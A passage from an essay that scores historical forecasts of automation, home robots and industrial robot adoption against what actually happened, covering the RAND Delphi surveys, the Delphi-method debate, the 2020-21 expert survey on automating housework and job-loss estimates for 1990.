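| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s | At least +30 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 2002 | — | Driverless taxis in some cities from 2020, no automated highways | +18 for taxis, at least +24 for highways |
| Newspapers printed in the home | 2002–2010 | — | By about 1995 readers could print newspaper pages from the web | −15 to −7 |
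| Direct link between brain and computer extends intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers but do not extend intelligence | At least +16 |
| International agreements guarantee everyone a minimum income | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not by 2026 | At least +2 |

Even if the first commercial service counts as success, the median error for the automation panel's 13 items is at least 16 years. But the panel did well on air traffic control, links between stores and banks, legal searches and driverless trains. In each case an organisation could control the conditions or put the information into a standard form. Driverless trains, for example, run on their own track and so avoid the cyclists and other road users that driverless cars have to deal with.

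The experts underestimated how soon newspapers would be transmitted to homes. They expected this to happen in the 21st century, through a facsimile machine in every house. The web arrived earlier and made the machine unnecessary.

In its office forecast, the panel correctly identified work that computers could do but overestimated how many jobs would disappear as a result. Computers took over payroll, billing and much filing, yet the number of US clerical workers rose during the 1970s.

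The panellists' 90% dates, typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% dates, made little allowance for such errors. The median 50% date for robot services was 24 years away, so at that ratio the panel would have been 90% confident of having them by about 2007.

Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), RAND's look back at the survey, counts automated translators among the many predictions that had come true. That is fair if timing is ignored, but grammatically correct translation took about four decades longer than the automation panel expected. Bauman also mentions that robots had eliminated some jobs, which is a much weaker outcome than the predicted loss of a quarter of the workforce.

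### What the panel expected for employment

Almost all the automation panellists thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption, and the panel rated ten of them. It favoured creating new types of employment and retraining people who had lost their jobs. It gave the lowest ratings to a law protecting household and service jobs from automation, which it considered ineffective, undesirable and unlikely.

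Gordon and Helmer were more pessimistic. They wrote that the automated economy might need only the ablest people to manage it, and that a majority of the population might become "economically useless". One respondent disagreed completely, arguing that the level of technology was unrelated to the level of employment and that technological change was no faster than in the previous hundred years.

*Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a surge of alarm in the 1960s about technology destroying jobs. Simon's optimism was not unusual, however. He noted in the 1966 letter that a presidential commission on automation had reached a similar conclusion.

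The dissenter and Simon were more accurate about total employment, although particular groups of workers did lose their jobs. The pessimists were wrong partly because they expected automation too early. If robots had done most menial work by 1988, the economy would have had far less time to create other jobs. Because their unemployment forecast depended on this mistaken technical forecast, its failure does not show what would happen if machines could do most human work.

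### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to score the list.

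Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains how Albright scored the forecasts. Each judge rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking, with 3 meaning "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

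Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence, about half or fewer were correct. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967 and continued to do so. Lower costs let more people experiment and learn, which led to further improvements.

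This fits the RAND results, in which several of the best forecasts were about information systems. But forecasters in 1967 could use the trend to predict the falling price of a calculation more reliably than machine intelligence, because nobody knew how many calculations, or which ones, it would take to understand a sentence or load a dishwasher.

People also did not always want what was technically possible. The economist John Kay writes in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (1998) that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, but people did not want them. Kay thinks that someone extrapolating past progress from 1966 would have expected too much in every field except electronics.

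Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that for each innovation on their main list, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would agree with about 90–95% of those opinions. Muehlhauser concludes that this probably did mean a 90–95% chance of success. After the main list, they added 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances between about 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have given the innovations on the main list more than 83%.

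If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). For computers and communication alone, a 90% chance on each forecast and an 80% success rate would give about 0.17, well below 0.25.

There are two reasons for caution. Many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and the judges disagreed most about those. Muehlhauser also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same list, so we cannot tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have.

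### The dispute over Delphi surveys

Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their survey's questions were ambiguous, that some asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually, and that membership changed from round to round. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. The published participation rates imply that 26 people answered at least once but only four answered every time. Some of the apparent change in opinion may therefore have come from new people joining.

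In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) drew up a list of hypothetical AI products and used the Delphi method to question AI experts about them. They asked for two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for commercial sale, so that a forecaster could not later count a laboratory demonstration as a commercial success. The experts also judged whether applications of the products were possible and desirable. Firschein and colleagues were more cautious than Simon and Newell had been in 1957, and thought machines were still far from intelligence as complex as human thought.

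The strongest attack on the Delphi method came from within RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) assessed it against the normal standards for designing questionnaires, choosing samples, using experts and interpreting results. He called Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments. He accepted only that it might be useful as an informal way to generate ideas. RAND noted in the preface that organisations around the world had by then published hundreds of Delphi studies.

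The 1964 survey supports much of this criticism. Its panels were small and unstable, and half the respondents came from the organisation running the survey. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. On the IQ item, the experts converged on dates between 1984 and 2000, all decades too early. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that telling people the group's answer puts mild pressure on them to conform.

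They defended Delphi by arguing that the objections to it generally applied even more strongly to less systematic ways of consulting experts. Governments have to plan decades ahead, they said, and will rely on somebody's judgement. In a meeting, a persuasive speaker or a senior colleague can sway the group, whereas in a Delphi questionnaire experts answer anonymously and dissenters are asked for their reasons.

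RAND tested this claim in 1968 with experiments in which groups estimated facts that the organisers could check. Dalkey (1969) reported the results in *The Delphi Method*. Anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate more often than not, whereas face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. These results support Delphi as a way of combining what people already know. They are weaker evidence for forecasts of household robots, because no panellist in 1964 had the knowledge that would have produced the right date.

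## Housework and home robots

The RAND panel expected household robots to be widespread by 1988. Other forecasters named 1976, 1990, 2013 and 2020, yet by late 2026 no machine on the market could do a home's general chores on its own. Households instead adopted single-purpose machines such as washing machines, dishwashers and, from the early 2000s, robot vacuum cleaners. Experts who forecast specialised machines were more accurate than those who forecast general-purpose robots.

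### The mechanical housemaid

In 1962, the British engineer Meredith Thring built a robot that could clear a table. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1962 – Table-Clearing Robot*, a photoelectric "eye" detected a mug, pressure sensors controlled the hand's grip, and a turntable carried the mug aside to make room for the next one.

This was a real demonstration of one small task. In 1966 the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World* presented Thring's "Able Mabel" as an example of the robots of 1976, one that would run a bath, make the bed and lay out clothes. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1966 – Able Mabel*, the machine was a prop, probably with a person hidden inside, and the BBC ran the film backwards to make it appear to plug itself in accurately.

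Smithsonian Magazine's *3D-TV, Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids* describes Thring's appearance a year later in an American television programme about the home of 2001. He wanted a "maid of all work" that would remember its instructions, including that "it mustn't run over the baby". It had to climb stairs and get through doors, but it could have three or four hands, since he saw no reason for it to look human.

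Isaac Asimov, one of the respondents to the RAND survey, was more cautious. The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014) quotes his 1964 forecast that robots would exist in 2014 but would "neither be common nor very good". He imagined a robot housemaid at the 2014 World's Fair that was "large, clumsy, slow-moving" but capable of general cleaning. Research laboratories had robots close to this by 2014.

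Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought in 1975 that a useful and economical household robot "could be made almost immediately". In the talk printed in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*, he proposed starting with floors. The owner would attach a handle and guide the robot around a room, and it would then repeat the job alone. Fredkin expected washing dishes to be hard and making beds to be fairly easy. Floors did come first, as he expected, but it took about 25 years. Making beds turned out to be hard because the robot has to handle cloth.

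### Engelberger and the robots of the 1980s

In April 1984 there were about 4,000 personal robots in American homes. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house*, J. M. Cabet, who chaired a technology consultancy, predicted 4 to 5 million by 1990, which would have required the number to triple every year. The robots cost $1,700 to $4,500 and could carry a drink, watch for burglars and do some light cleaning. A Denver lawyer who had bought one said it "doesn't really help much at this point". People at a robot congress in Albuquerque that year repeatedly asked, "What does it do?", according to a report quoted by Tedium (2018).

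Joseph Engelberger had better credentials, since he had founded the first robot company and sold robots to car factories. A 1982 New York Times article, reprinted in Afflictor's *Joseph Engelberger*, reported that a robot called Isaac would probably be serving coffee to the directors of Engelberger's company in 1985. Engelberger expected robotics companies to begin selling similar machines for homes and businesses in the 1990s.

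By 1987 he was planning a $50,000 household helper that would cook, clean, mow the lawn, clear snow and repair the washing machine. In Fortune's *Invasion of the Service Robots* (1987), he compared it with hiring a practical nurse at $9 an hour. At that wage, $50,000 pays for about 5,600 hours, or 2.7 years of full-time work, so the robot might have made sense for someone who needed constant care. A family that would otherwise hire a cleaner for three hours a week at the same rate would have needed about 36 years to recover the cost.

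David Nitzan, who ran the robotics laboratory at the research institute SRI International, disagreed with the plan. He thought it made more technical sense to build robots for single jobs, such as cleaning bathrooms, and sales so far have supported his view.

*A day in the life of Isaac* (Engelberger, 2000) argued that existing technology was already good enough to build a household robot for elderly or disabled people. Five years later, Engelberger told a robotics conference that he was "surprised and disappointed" that robots were not doing people's housework. According to Network World's *A robot in your future?* (2005), he had been unable to raise the money to build his.

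Other speakers at the conference gave reasons why investors might have been right to refuse. Paolo Pirjanian of Evolution Robotics said a robot able to interact with its surroundings cost far more than consumers would pay. A manager from the farm-equipment maker John Deere said the necessary technology, including the ability to manipulate objects, was decades away. Deere's experimental lawnmower had mistaken tall grass for a brick wall.

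Research in the following years supports the sceptics. *Robots as domestic servants?*, by the technology consultancy TTP, describes the PR2, a $400,000 research robot introduced in 2010. It could fold towels but made many mistakes, and robots of that time took about 25 minutes per towel. More investment in 2000 might have produced a machine useful for a few chores in a specially arranged kitchen, but hardly a general household helper.

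### A robot in every home

In *A Robot in Every Home*, a 2007 essay in Scientific American, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s. He expected robots to become "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives" but gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast's timing. He also expected most of them to be so specialised that people would probably not call them robots, which describes the robot vacuum cleaner well.

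The comparison with computers was weaker. Gates pointed out that laser range finders had fallen in price from about $10,000 to $2,000 within a few years. But Network World had already noted that robotics had no equivalent of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Cheaper sensors and processors also did not solve the problem of how to program a robot to pick up a sock.

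Gates reported that South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. By July 2006, the target was 2020, according to UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006), and the ministry was about to test robots costing $1,000 to $2,000 in 1,000 households. The robots were supposed to clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors. The ministry set these dates as targets for an industry it wanted to build, so they are weaker evidence about expert judgement than a neutral forecast would be.

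One Korean home robot, described in the South China Morning Post's *I, robot*, cost about 2 million won and offered news, weather, karaoke and recipes. A researcher said people would not need a computer in the kitchen because the robot could come in and tell them the recipe. Phones and tablets soon offered the same services at a lower price.

Japanese forecasters were just as hopeful. The Korea Herald (2003) reported that the Mitsubishi Research Institute expected household robots to take off in 2010 and every household to own at least one by 2020. The newspaper also listed three forecasts of the 2010 market for service robots, ranging from $20 billion to $70 billion. In 2007 the Italian roboticist Bruno Siciliano said that home robots would be as common as cars in about 20 years, according to Associated Content.

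The forecasts in the table are much more accurate if robot vacuum cleaners count as home robots. For example, The New Atlantis reported that the United Nations had predicted millions of robots in homes by 2005. Gates cites an industry estimate that about two million personal robots were in use in 2004.

| Forecast | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 1964: robots exist in 2014 but are neither common nor very good | Correct for general-purpose home robots | 0 |
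| *Tomorrow's World*, 1966: robot housemaids in 1976 | Not by 2026 | At least +50 |
| Fredkin, 1975: a useful floor-cleaning robot almost immediately | Robot vacuums on sale from about 2001 | About +25 |
| Engelberger, 1982: home robots on sale in the 1990s | Robot vacuums from about 2001; general-purpose robots offered for delivery in 2026 | +2 to +11 for vacuums, at least +27 for general-purpose robots |
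| Cabet, 1984: 4 to 5 million robots in US homes by 1990 | The most popular robot vacuum, the Roomba, had sold only 1.2 million by 2005 | More than +15 |
| United Nations, early 2000s: millions of home robots by 2005 | About two million personal robots in 2004 | About 0 |
| Mitsubishi Research Institute, by 2003: a robot in every household by 2020 | Not by 2026 | At least +6 |
| South Korean ministry: a robot in every home by 2013, later by 2020 | Not by 2026 | At least +13 for the first date, +6 for the second |
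| Siciliano, 2007: home robots as common as cars by about 2027 | Not yet due, but far off in 2026 | Unresolved |

### Why appliances did not end housework

Even a machine that does a chore well may save a household less time than expected. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek compared American time-use surveys and found that women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Over the same period, most homes acquired electricity, running water and a washing machine. Time spent on laundry increased because families owned more clothes and washed them more often.

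In the 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained why household technology hadn't reduced mothers' work. Many of the new technologies replaced the work of husbands, children and servants, who had chopped wood, carried water and beaten rugs. Many families had been sending their washing to commercial laundries, and the washing machine brought that work back into the home. Standards of cleanliness also rose, and cars added driving to mothers' work.

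As with weaving, extra demand can cancel out the labour saved. If a washing machine cuts the work per load from four hours to one and the family washes four times as often, the time spent on laundry stays the same.

The economist Valerie Ramey estimated that American women of working age did about 18 hours less housework a week in 2005 than in 1900, with the decline coming mostly after 1965. Men did 13 hours more, and the average for the whole population rose slightly. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *The future(s) of unpaid work* that time spent on cooking, cleaning and laundry in the UK fell dramatically between the 1920s and the 2000s. They credit both appliances and changes in how people live. Appliances saved time on particular chores, but other work filled much of the gap.

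Households also do not buy every machine that works. Only 25% of Japanese households had a dishwasher in 2014, compared with 41% of British ones in 2011. Smaller homes may be one reason, and who controls the money may be another. Japanese households are more likely to own a dishwasher when the woman earns more, but her income makes no such difference to whether they buy an air conditioner. Cowan argued earlier that adoption depends partly on who controls the household budget and whose time the family values.

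### Why laundry is hard for a robot

The washing machine automated washing decades ago, but people still collect, sort, fold and put away the clothes. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry as well as shop staff in the early 2020s. A robot that takes a shirt from a basket and folds it has to solve several problems:

1. **Finding the shirt.** The clothes lie in a heap, and most of each garment is out of sight. A crease can look like an edge, and a black sock on black trousers is barely visible.
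2. **Grasping it.** The gripper has to take hold of one layer of one garment. If it picks up two layers, the shirt will not unfold, and if it pulls too hard on a caught sleeve, the fabric may tear.
3. **Working out its shape.** Six numbers describe where a mug is and which way it faces, three for position and three for orientation. A shirt can bend anywhere. Even a rough model with a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200 numbers, three for each point, and the camera cannot see the points hidden inside the folds.
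4. **Recovering from errors.** Suppose folding takes 20 movements and each works 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the robot notices each failure and can try again once, the chance rises to about 95%. Noticing is difficult, though, because a badly folded shirt can look much like a half-folded one.
5. **Working near people.** An arm strong enough to lift a full basket can injure a child. Industrial robots often work behind fences, but a home robot has to slow down or stop whenever somebody comes close.

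Thring's robot avoided most of these problems because a mug keeps its shape and the table was clear of clutter. Robots have since improved. TTP reports that the time a robot takes to fold a towel fell from 25 minutes to one minute in about a decade.

The newer systems use a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used such models to fold laundry with several kinds of robot without retraining for each task, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The main obstacle is a lack of training data. Language models learn from billions of pages of existing text, but someone has to produce each example for a robot with a physical machine or a detailed simulation. Fredkin's idea of guiding the robot by hand was an early version of training robots by example.

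### Lehdonvirta's survey of 65 experts

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Lehdonvirta and colleagues ran a Delphi survey on how much unpaid domestic work AI could take over. They surveyed 65 AI experts, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan, including academics, corporate researchers and business people. For each of 17 tasks, the experts estimated what percentage of the time people currently spend on it could be automated in five and in ten years. After seeing the group's answers, 57 of the experts revised at least some of their own estimates.

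The University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* reports expert forecasts of the share of time spent on housework and care work that could be automated. The average forecast was 27% within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year figure was 44% for housework and 28% for care work. Among individual tasks, grocery shopping had the highest figure, at 59%, and physical childcare had the lowest, at 21%. Cooking and cleaning were at 46%.

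The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. The most pessimistic thought 9% of the time could be automated within ten years, and the most optimistic thought 72%. Corporate researchers, who try to make the technology work, gave a lower average (35%) than academics (40%) or business people (42%).

British experts expected more automation than Japanese ones, 42% compared with 36%. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK but less optimistic in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men see little demand for domestic automation because they do so little housework. Working-age men in Japan spend only 18% as much time on it as women do, compared with 56% in the UK. This is plausible, but dividing 65 people by country and gender leaves small groups, and other differences between the groups, such as age, could explain the result.

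The average also gives ironing the same weight as cooking, although most people spend far more time cooking. The survey asked only what would be technically possible, but many experts could not separate that from what families would accept. One expert thought childcare would be "the very last thing" society would hand over to machines.

BBC News' *Robots to do 39% of domestic chores by 2033, say experts* counted the forecast's ten years from publication. But the experts answered in 2020 and 2021, and the project's website at Nihon University gives 2026 and 2031 as the target years. The five-year forecast of 27% is therefore due now.

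The forecast looks too optimistic for work done by hand. Robot vacuums and mops do part of the cleaning, but no widely sold machine loads the dishwasher, irons a shirt or changes a bed. The forecast looks better for tasks that mainly involve information, because the survey counted any use of AI as automation, and AI models can plan meals, compare prices, fill in forms and explain homework. The experts rated care work, which included teaching children, as harder to automate than housework. Teaching now looks easier to automate than housework, an example of Moravec's paradox, the tendency for machines to struggle with physical skills that people find easy. Unless robots improve quickly, the forecast of 44% for housework by 2031 will also prove too optimistic.

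### Home robots in 2026

Household robots, mostly vacuum cleaners and mops, are the most widely produced robots in the world, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. General-purpose robots are only now reaching consumers. The Norwegian company 1X opened a waiting list for NEO, a humanoid household robot, and planned US deliveries for 2026. NEO costs about $20,000, or $499 a month. Adjusted for inflation, the purchase price is about a seventh of what Fredkin and Engelberger expected to charge.

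In December 2017 the roboticist Theo Theodoridis told the University of Salford (2017) that he could imagine service robots being on sale "within the next ten years or so", once they became affordable. NEO fits that forecast if being on sale is enough. But when 1X began taking orders in October 2025, it said that its staff could steer NEO remotely, with the owner's permission, through chores it had not yet learned. A chore done this way is not automated, because a person is still doing it from somewhere else. Recordings of these sessions can, however, help train the robot. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company AgiBot runs about 100 remotely operated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day to collect such data.

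Robots working without an operator still perform poorly on tests of household activities. In the 2025 competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of such activities, the best team's system achieved about 26% of the required objectives and fully completed 12.4% of tasks. On RLBench, a set of simpler manipulation tasks, the best success rate was 89.4%. Stanford HAI attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes, but both benchmarks run in simulation. A more likely explanation is that BEHAVIOR-1K's tasks are longer and give the robot more chances to fail. Performance could be worse in a real kitchen, with wet dishes and a child in the way.

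## Factory robots and the forecasts for 1990

Robots were much easier to introduce in factories than in homes, because engineers could arrange the work to suit the machine. The industrial robot of the early 1980s was a programmable arm that stood in one place and repeated the same movements all day. US factories had about 7,000 of them at the end of 1982, mainly for welding, painting and loading other machines. Forecasters predicted both how many robots there would be by 1990 and how many jobs they would replace, so it is possible to see which part of a forecast went wrong.

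The most careful forecast was for 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, and the actual number was about 37,000. Predictions that robots would destroy or create millions of jobs by then were much less accurate.

### The automatic factory of 1985

Some experts had expected whole factories to run themselves by then. In the early 1970s the production engineers' association CIRP used the Delphi method to forecast developments in manufacturing. M. Eugene Merchant of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron reported the results, probably first in a 1971 article in the *CIRP Annals*. *NEL/MTIRA Technological Forecast for the Computer Control of Machine Tools* lists that article among its references.

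The experts largely agreed on 94 forecasts. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reproduces the three that Merchant considered most important for the automatic factory:

- By 1980, software that fully automates and optimises every step in making a part would be in wide use.
- By 1985, full on-line automation of complete plants under a central computer would be a reality.
- By 1990, more than half of new machine tools would belong to integrated systems that pass parts from one machine to the next.

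The software forecast was at least 25 years too early. In *Manufacturing*, Merchant, Dornfeld and Wright (2005) still listed process modelling and optimisation among the hardest steps to integrate into a computerised factory.

The forecast error for complete plants depends on what counts as a complete plant. Ayres (1989), in *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, reported that the United States had only 46 flexible manufacturing systems at the start of 1985. These are groups of machine tools that share a computer and an automatic transport system, and they usually fill only part of a plant. The Japanese company Fanuc ran some machine tools unattended in the 1980s, but only for parts that didn't need great precision, and workers had to set up the tools by hand. Since about 2001, Fanuc has had a robot factory that can run for weeks without supervision. If one such plant is enough to fulfill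 the forecast, the forecast was about 16 years too early.

The 1990 forecast also failed. In 1983 only a third of new machine tools in the US followed a computer program, and even an optimistic forecast cited by Ayres was for no more than 280 flexible systems by 1990.

Baudin points out that small computers were already replacing large central ones in factories by 1975, so the experts were wrong about the design as well as the date. Merchant later called the development of integrated manufacturing a "long, frustrating struggle" and blamed companies for neglecting the people who had to work with the new systems.

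### How Ayres and Miller estimated what robots could do

In *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University estimated how many jobs robots would be able to do, rather than how many robots would be sold. They asked companies what share of the jobs in various occupations could be taken over by robots already on sale, and what share by a coming generation with basic sight or touch. They based their averages on 16 responses and gave some firms more weight according to size.

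| Occupation | Share of jobs existing robots could do | Share robots with basic senses could do |
|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 44% | 66% |
| Welders and flame cutters | 27% | 49% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 30% |

The answers varied widely. For painters and existing robots, they ranged from 30% to 100%.

Ayres and Miller then extended the results from metalworking to all manufacturing. They concluded that existing robots could eventually replace about 1 million of the country's 8 million operatives, and that robots with basic senses could replace 3 million. Operatives are the semi-skilled workers who run machines and assemble products. Ayres and Miller thought this would take at least twenty years and called the transition "hardly catastrophic" for the country as a whole, though they worried about the industrial states around the Great Lakes.

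These are estimates of technical feasibility, so low robot sales do not refute them. But they are based on sixteen companies, mostly in metalworking, which are a poor guide to what robots could do in a clothing factory or a bakery.

Ayres and Miller also thought it "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all manufacturing operatives by 2025, but US manufacturers still employed more than eight million production workers that year. The country had fewer than half a million industrial robots. If each robot did two jobs, replacing eight million workers would have taken four million robots.

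### Hunt and Hunt's forecast

Newspapers and magazines printed far more dramatic figures. The policy analyst Pat Choate warned that robots and foreign competition would probably displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, many of them before 1990. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted up to 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, and *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots.

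Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, showed that these figures could not be right. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by 1990, so 1.5 million technicians would mean ten for every robot. The two economists, both at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, also criticised Ayres and Miller, arguing that an estimate of what robots might do at some indefinite date could not show that schools were teaching obsolete skills.

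Their own method started from the number of robots that companies were likely to buy:

1. They forecast the number of robots for each type of work, in the car industry and in the rest of manufacturing. They used interviews, earlier forecasts and companies' plans. General Motors, for example, had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 in 1990.
2. They made a low forecast for an economy growing by 2% a year and a high one for growth of 3.5%. This gave 50,000 to 100,000 robots.
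3. Their interviews suggested that a robot replaces one worker per shift. They assumed two shifts a day, so each robot would displace two jobs, or 100,000 to 200,000 in total.
4. They estimated that making, installing and maintaining the robots would create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs.

They compared the losses with existing employment and found that robots would displace 27–37% of car painters' jobs but would not be a general problem for the country. At the rate of the late 1970s, ordinary productivity growth would have eliminated 4.6 million manufacturing jobs by 1990 if output had stayed the same, 23 times the highest estimate for robots.

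### How many robots there were

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) reports that the United States had 37,000 industrial robots. Two later counts from the industry's trade association help date when the larger forecasts came true. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives 53,000 robots, and Assembly's *Robotics industry had a record 2005* gives about 158,000. The dates in the table are approximate because they assume steady growth between the counts. Hunt and Hunt collected the other forecasts.

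| Forecaster | Robots forecast for 1990 | Forecast divided by actual number | Year reached | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low | 50,000 | 1.4 | 1994 | +4 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | 1998–2001 | +8 to +11 |
| Paul Aron, securities analyst | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 | 2000 | +10 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high | 100,000 | 2.7 | 2001 | +11 |
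| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 | 2003 | +13 |
| Delphi survey by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 | 4.1 | 2005 | +15 |
| Joseph Engelberger, robot maker | 150,000 | 4.1 | 2005 | +15 |

Every forecast was too high. Hunt and Hunt came closest, but the actual number was still below what they considered the minimum.

Hunt and Hunt had the information for a better forecast. They pointed out that new production technology spreads slowly, and reported that the number of computers in the US had grown by about 25% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools by about 15%. Yet they assumed that the number of robots would grow by 30–40% a year. If it had grown as fast as the number of computers, there would have been about 42,000 robots by the end of 1990. If it had grown at the rate of machine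 tools, there would have been 21,000. The actual number was between the two.

For a few years the forecasts seemed right. Ayres put the number of robots at about 25,000 in 1986, which implies growth of 37% a year since 1982. Growth then fell to about 10% a year.

### Which part of the job estimate went wrong

Hunt and Hunt's estimate of the net effect on jobs can be written as:

net jobs lost = robots × jobs displaced per robot − jobs created

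Both forecasts assume that each robot eliminates two jobs and creates 0.64. The low forecast therefore gives a net loss of 68,000 jobs (50,000 × 2 − 32,000), and the high one gives 136,000. With the actual 37,000 robots, the same assumptions give a net loss of about 50,000 jobs (74,000 − 23,680). Overestimating the number of robots was enough to make the low forecast about a third higher than this figure and the high forecast nearly three times as large.

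The number of jobs created per robot was probably also too high. According to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, imports filled over 80% of new robot orders in the third quarter of 1990, which put much of the manufacturing work abroad. The surviving US robot companies employed only 1,345 people in 1989, whereas *Newsweek* had printed a forecast of 800,000 for 1990. If robots had created no US jobs, the net loss would have been 74,000, still close to the low forecast.

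### Why factories bought fewer robots

A robot was only part of the cost of automating a job. Hunt and Hunt cite a typical installation that cost $125,000, including $55,000 for the robot. The rest covered design, conveyors, safety equipment, programming and lost production. US companies usually wanted to recover such an investment within two or three years. A robot that replaced two workers therefore had to save roughly $21,000 to $31,000 per worker each year, before maintenance. If the robot had been the only expense, $9,000 to $14,000 would have been enough. Cheaper robots did not solve this problem. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* still put the robot at only about a third of the cost of a complete system.

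Most robots also could not see or feel, so they failed if a part arrived a little out of place. Car makers could position a car body precisely for welding, but assembly involves many small parts that vary and sometimes jam. General Motors expected assembly to be the largest use of its robots by 1990, accounting for 5,000 of the planned 14,000. Ayres wrote in 1988 that practical assembly robots had appeared only after 1980 and that industry had not yet widely accepted them.

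Then the car industry, the largest buyer of robots, cut its orders. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from car makers, who blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. Its sales fell to $103 million in 1987 before recovering to $223 million in 1990. Hunt and Hunt had warned that robot sales would fall in a downturn, but their low forecast did not allow for such a large drop.

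Technology cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan had 176,000 robots when the US had 37,000. The Commerce Department points out that Japan was short of workers, while American manufacturers could hire unskilled and semi-skilled workers for less than the cost of a robot. It also cites union opposition and older factories that were harder to adapt.

Ayres concluded that market forecasts for automation had been "consistently overoptimistic". In the same article he predicted that direct manufacturing labour would decline to "an insignificant level" before the second or third decade of the 21st century, but this forecast was also too early.

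### What robots did to employment

Economists could measure the effect of robots on jobs once robots were more common. US factories had about 225,000 robots by 2012, according to Tobe (2013) in *2012 record year for US robot industry*. In *Robots and Jobs*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared US local labour markets that had many jobs in industries adopting robots with those that had few, between 1990 and 2007. They used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to separate the effect of robots from that of local economic trouble.

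Employment and wages fell in the more exposed areas relative to the others. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Hunt and Hunt's figure was two, and the difference is partly because people who lose factory jobs spend less at local businesses. The national estimate is less certain than the local comparison because it depends on assumptions about how cheaper goods from one area affect jobs in others.

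Studies of other countries found smaller effects on total employment. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) found no significant fall in total employment across 17 countries, although low-skilled workers' share of employment declined. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Most German factory workers kept their jobs, while young people found fewer openings in manufacturing. Hunt and Hunt had predicted this pattern in 1983, writing that new workers might find "more and more factory gates closed".

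The moderate warnings were therefore premature, and the dramatic ones also overestimated the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate implies that robots had eliminated about 400,000 US jobs by 2007, a small fraction of Choate's 10 to 15 million. US manufacturing did lose nearly six million jobs between 2000 and 2010, but robots can explain only a small part of that.

### Nilsson's forecast without a date

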